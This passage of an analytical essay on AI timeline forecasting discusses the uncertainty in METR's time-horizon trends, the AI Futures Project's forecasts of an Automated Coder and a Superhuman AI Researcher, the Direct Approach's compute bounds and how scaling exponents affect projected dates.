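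The published 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was already very wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The test set had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That left five it never solved, too few to put much of an upper limit on its horizon.

### How uncertain the trend is

An error that changes every time horizon by the same percentage leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also distort the doubling time, but this possibility is untested.

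The choice of period matters more. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimates doubling times of about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. The table shows how long it would take to get from a 12-hour horizon to two longer ones at each rate, counting only working hours.

| Target horizon | 135-day doubling | 185-day doubling | 210-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
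| One month of work (167 hours) | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 2.7 years | 3.7 years | 4.2 years |

Lowering the starting horizon by 40 percent would add only three to five months to the forecast. The growth rate and the target affect the date more than most of the modelling choices in METR's note.

Equal steps on the time-horizon plot may not mean equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the current set,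 will follow the same line.

Long tasks may also differ less from short ones than they seem to. Cotra points out that people can usually break a month-long software project into shorter pieces, while a one-hour task is nearly impossible to divide. AI agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might therefore complete projects of any length by dividing them up. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because planning a clean division of a six-month project might take two months.

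The same data can even give very different growth rates, depending on how progress is measured. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on how well they design and interpret experiments for eight AI research problems. One measure was how much less compute a model needed than a human expert to reach the same result. For the leading models, this advantage had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0). Measured by their final scores, the same models improved with a doubling time of 14.6 months and no recent acceleration.

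One clear advantage of capability forecasts is that results can contradict them quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. No training run could test a compute requirement of 10³³ FLOP that soon.

### How the AI Futures Project reaches its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its model on capabilities. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) considers extrapolating AI companies' revenue, which gives $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, but notes that nobody knows what revenue would indicate human-level AI. The group used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather give up its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

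*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two large weaknesses of this method. It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and the different assumptions can lead to very different dates.

They therefore added revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers). A simple version of the uplift method starts with an uplift of 2 times and doubles the excess over 1 every five months until uplift reaches 20 times, in May 2028. Corrected surveys of Anthropic staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. The three forecasters' overall medians for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

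In November 2026, the group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimates that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They then used several methods to forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

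| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending reported gains in staff productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only runs of the group's model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

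None of these methods takes a loss exponent as an input. An exponent could still affect a forecast indirectly if the forecaster calculated effective compute using an estimate of algorithmic progress that came from loss data.

The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods rely on the same METR report or on data from one company. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4 percent under even the group's most aggressive model. Such a surprise suggests that the model's structure or inputs were wrong in ways its stated uncertainty did not cover.

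### What current systems imply for the Direct Approach

By late 2026, AI systems could finish software tasks that take skilled people a day or more, and they had proved major theorems. Yet the largest estimated training runs used about 10²⁷ FLOP, at least six orders of magnitude less than Convergence Analysis's median requirements.

The Direct Approach would not have predicted this from loss. Under the refitted Hoffmann law, a judge with a slowdown of 53 would recognise text from a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP as machine-written after about 2,200 tokens. If better algorithms since 2022 are equivalent to 100 times more compute, this rises to about 5,000 tokens. That is still shorter than an average scientific paper and far below the median target of 21,000 tokens.

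These results don't contradict the method, which gives only an upper bound, but they limit how useful the bound is for forecasting. If systems can do much valuable work with a millionth of the compute, the bound gives little information about when they will be able to do the rest.

Most of the evidence comes from work that is easy to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest evaluations, which include tasks that need more judgement. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human-level AI would have to do this kind of work too, so it could still need well over 10²⁷ FLOP.

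Epoch AI's adjustment for past training runs treats every year without transformative AI the same way, however close that year's systems came. A forecaster who also counted those systems' abilities as evidence would probably lower their estimate of the compute required.

The choice of method now matters more than the choice of exponents. Convergence Analysis's probability of transformative AI by 2030 ranged from 10 to 24 percent across the three sets of Hoffmann parameters. The AI Futures forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

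### When exponents would matter again

A trend in capabilities over time reflects both growth in compute and better algorithms, and it continues only if their combined effect does. Greenblatt calculates that if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days, it would take about four years for AI to complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time. Greenblatt also expects growth in compute to start slowing around the end of that period. A forecaster who expects a slowdown still has to estimate an exponent, the one that relates ability to compute.

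Growth rates that Ord takes from Epoch AI give a rough scaling exponent for time horizons. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms add a threefold gain, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A horizon that doubles every 210 days then grows as effective compute to the power 0.49, and one that doubles every 135 days grows as effective compute to the power 0.75. Going from a 12-hour horizon to one year of work would take 4.6 orders of magnitude more effective compute with the first exponent, or 3.0 with the second.

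| Growth in effective compute | Years with an exponent of 0.49 | Years with an exponent of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times a year | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 4 times a year, with no further algorithmic progress | 7.6 | 4.9 |

Without algorithmic progress, the gap between the two exponents' forecasts widens from 1.5 to 2.7 years. The higher exponent may also be an overestimate. If developers scaled up reinforcement learning unusually fast in 2025, horizons would have grown faster that year even if their response to compute had not changed.

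The loss exponent itself would matter if developers exhausted the easy gains from reinforcement learning and better algorithms and had to rely on larger pretraining runs again. Each halving of the reducible loss would require nearly twice as much compute under the original Hoffmann fit as under the refit. Ord argues that scaling was worthwhile despite its poor returns because developers had much room to increase spending. As that room runs out, a difference of this size could determine whether they can afford another round of scaling.

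If AI speeds up its own development, the exponents of current methods may matter very little. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year, too soon for compute to grow by many orders of magnitude. AI researchers might also find a learning method with a better exponent. Ord cites the human mind as evidence that more efficient methods exist, since it reaches general intelligence without reading an entire internet of text.
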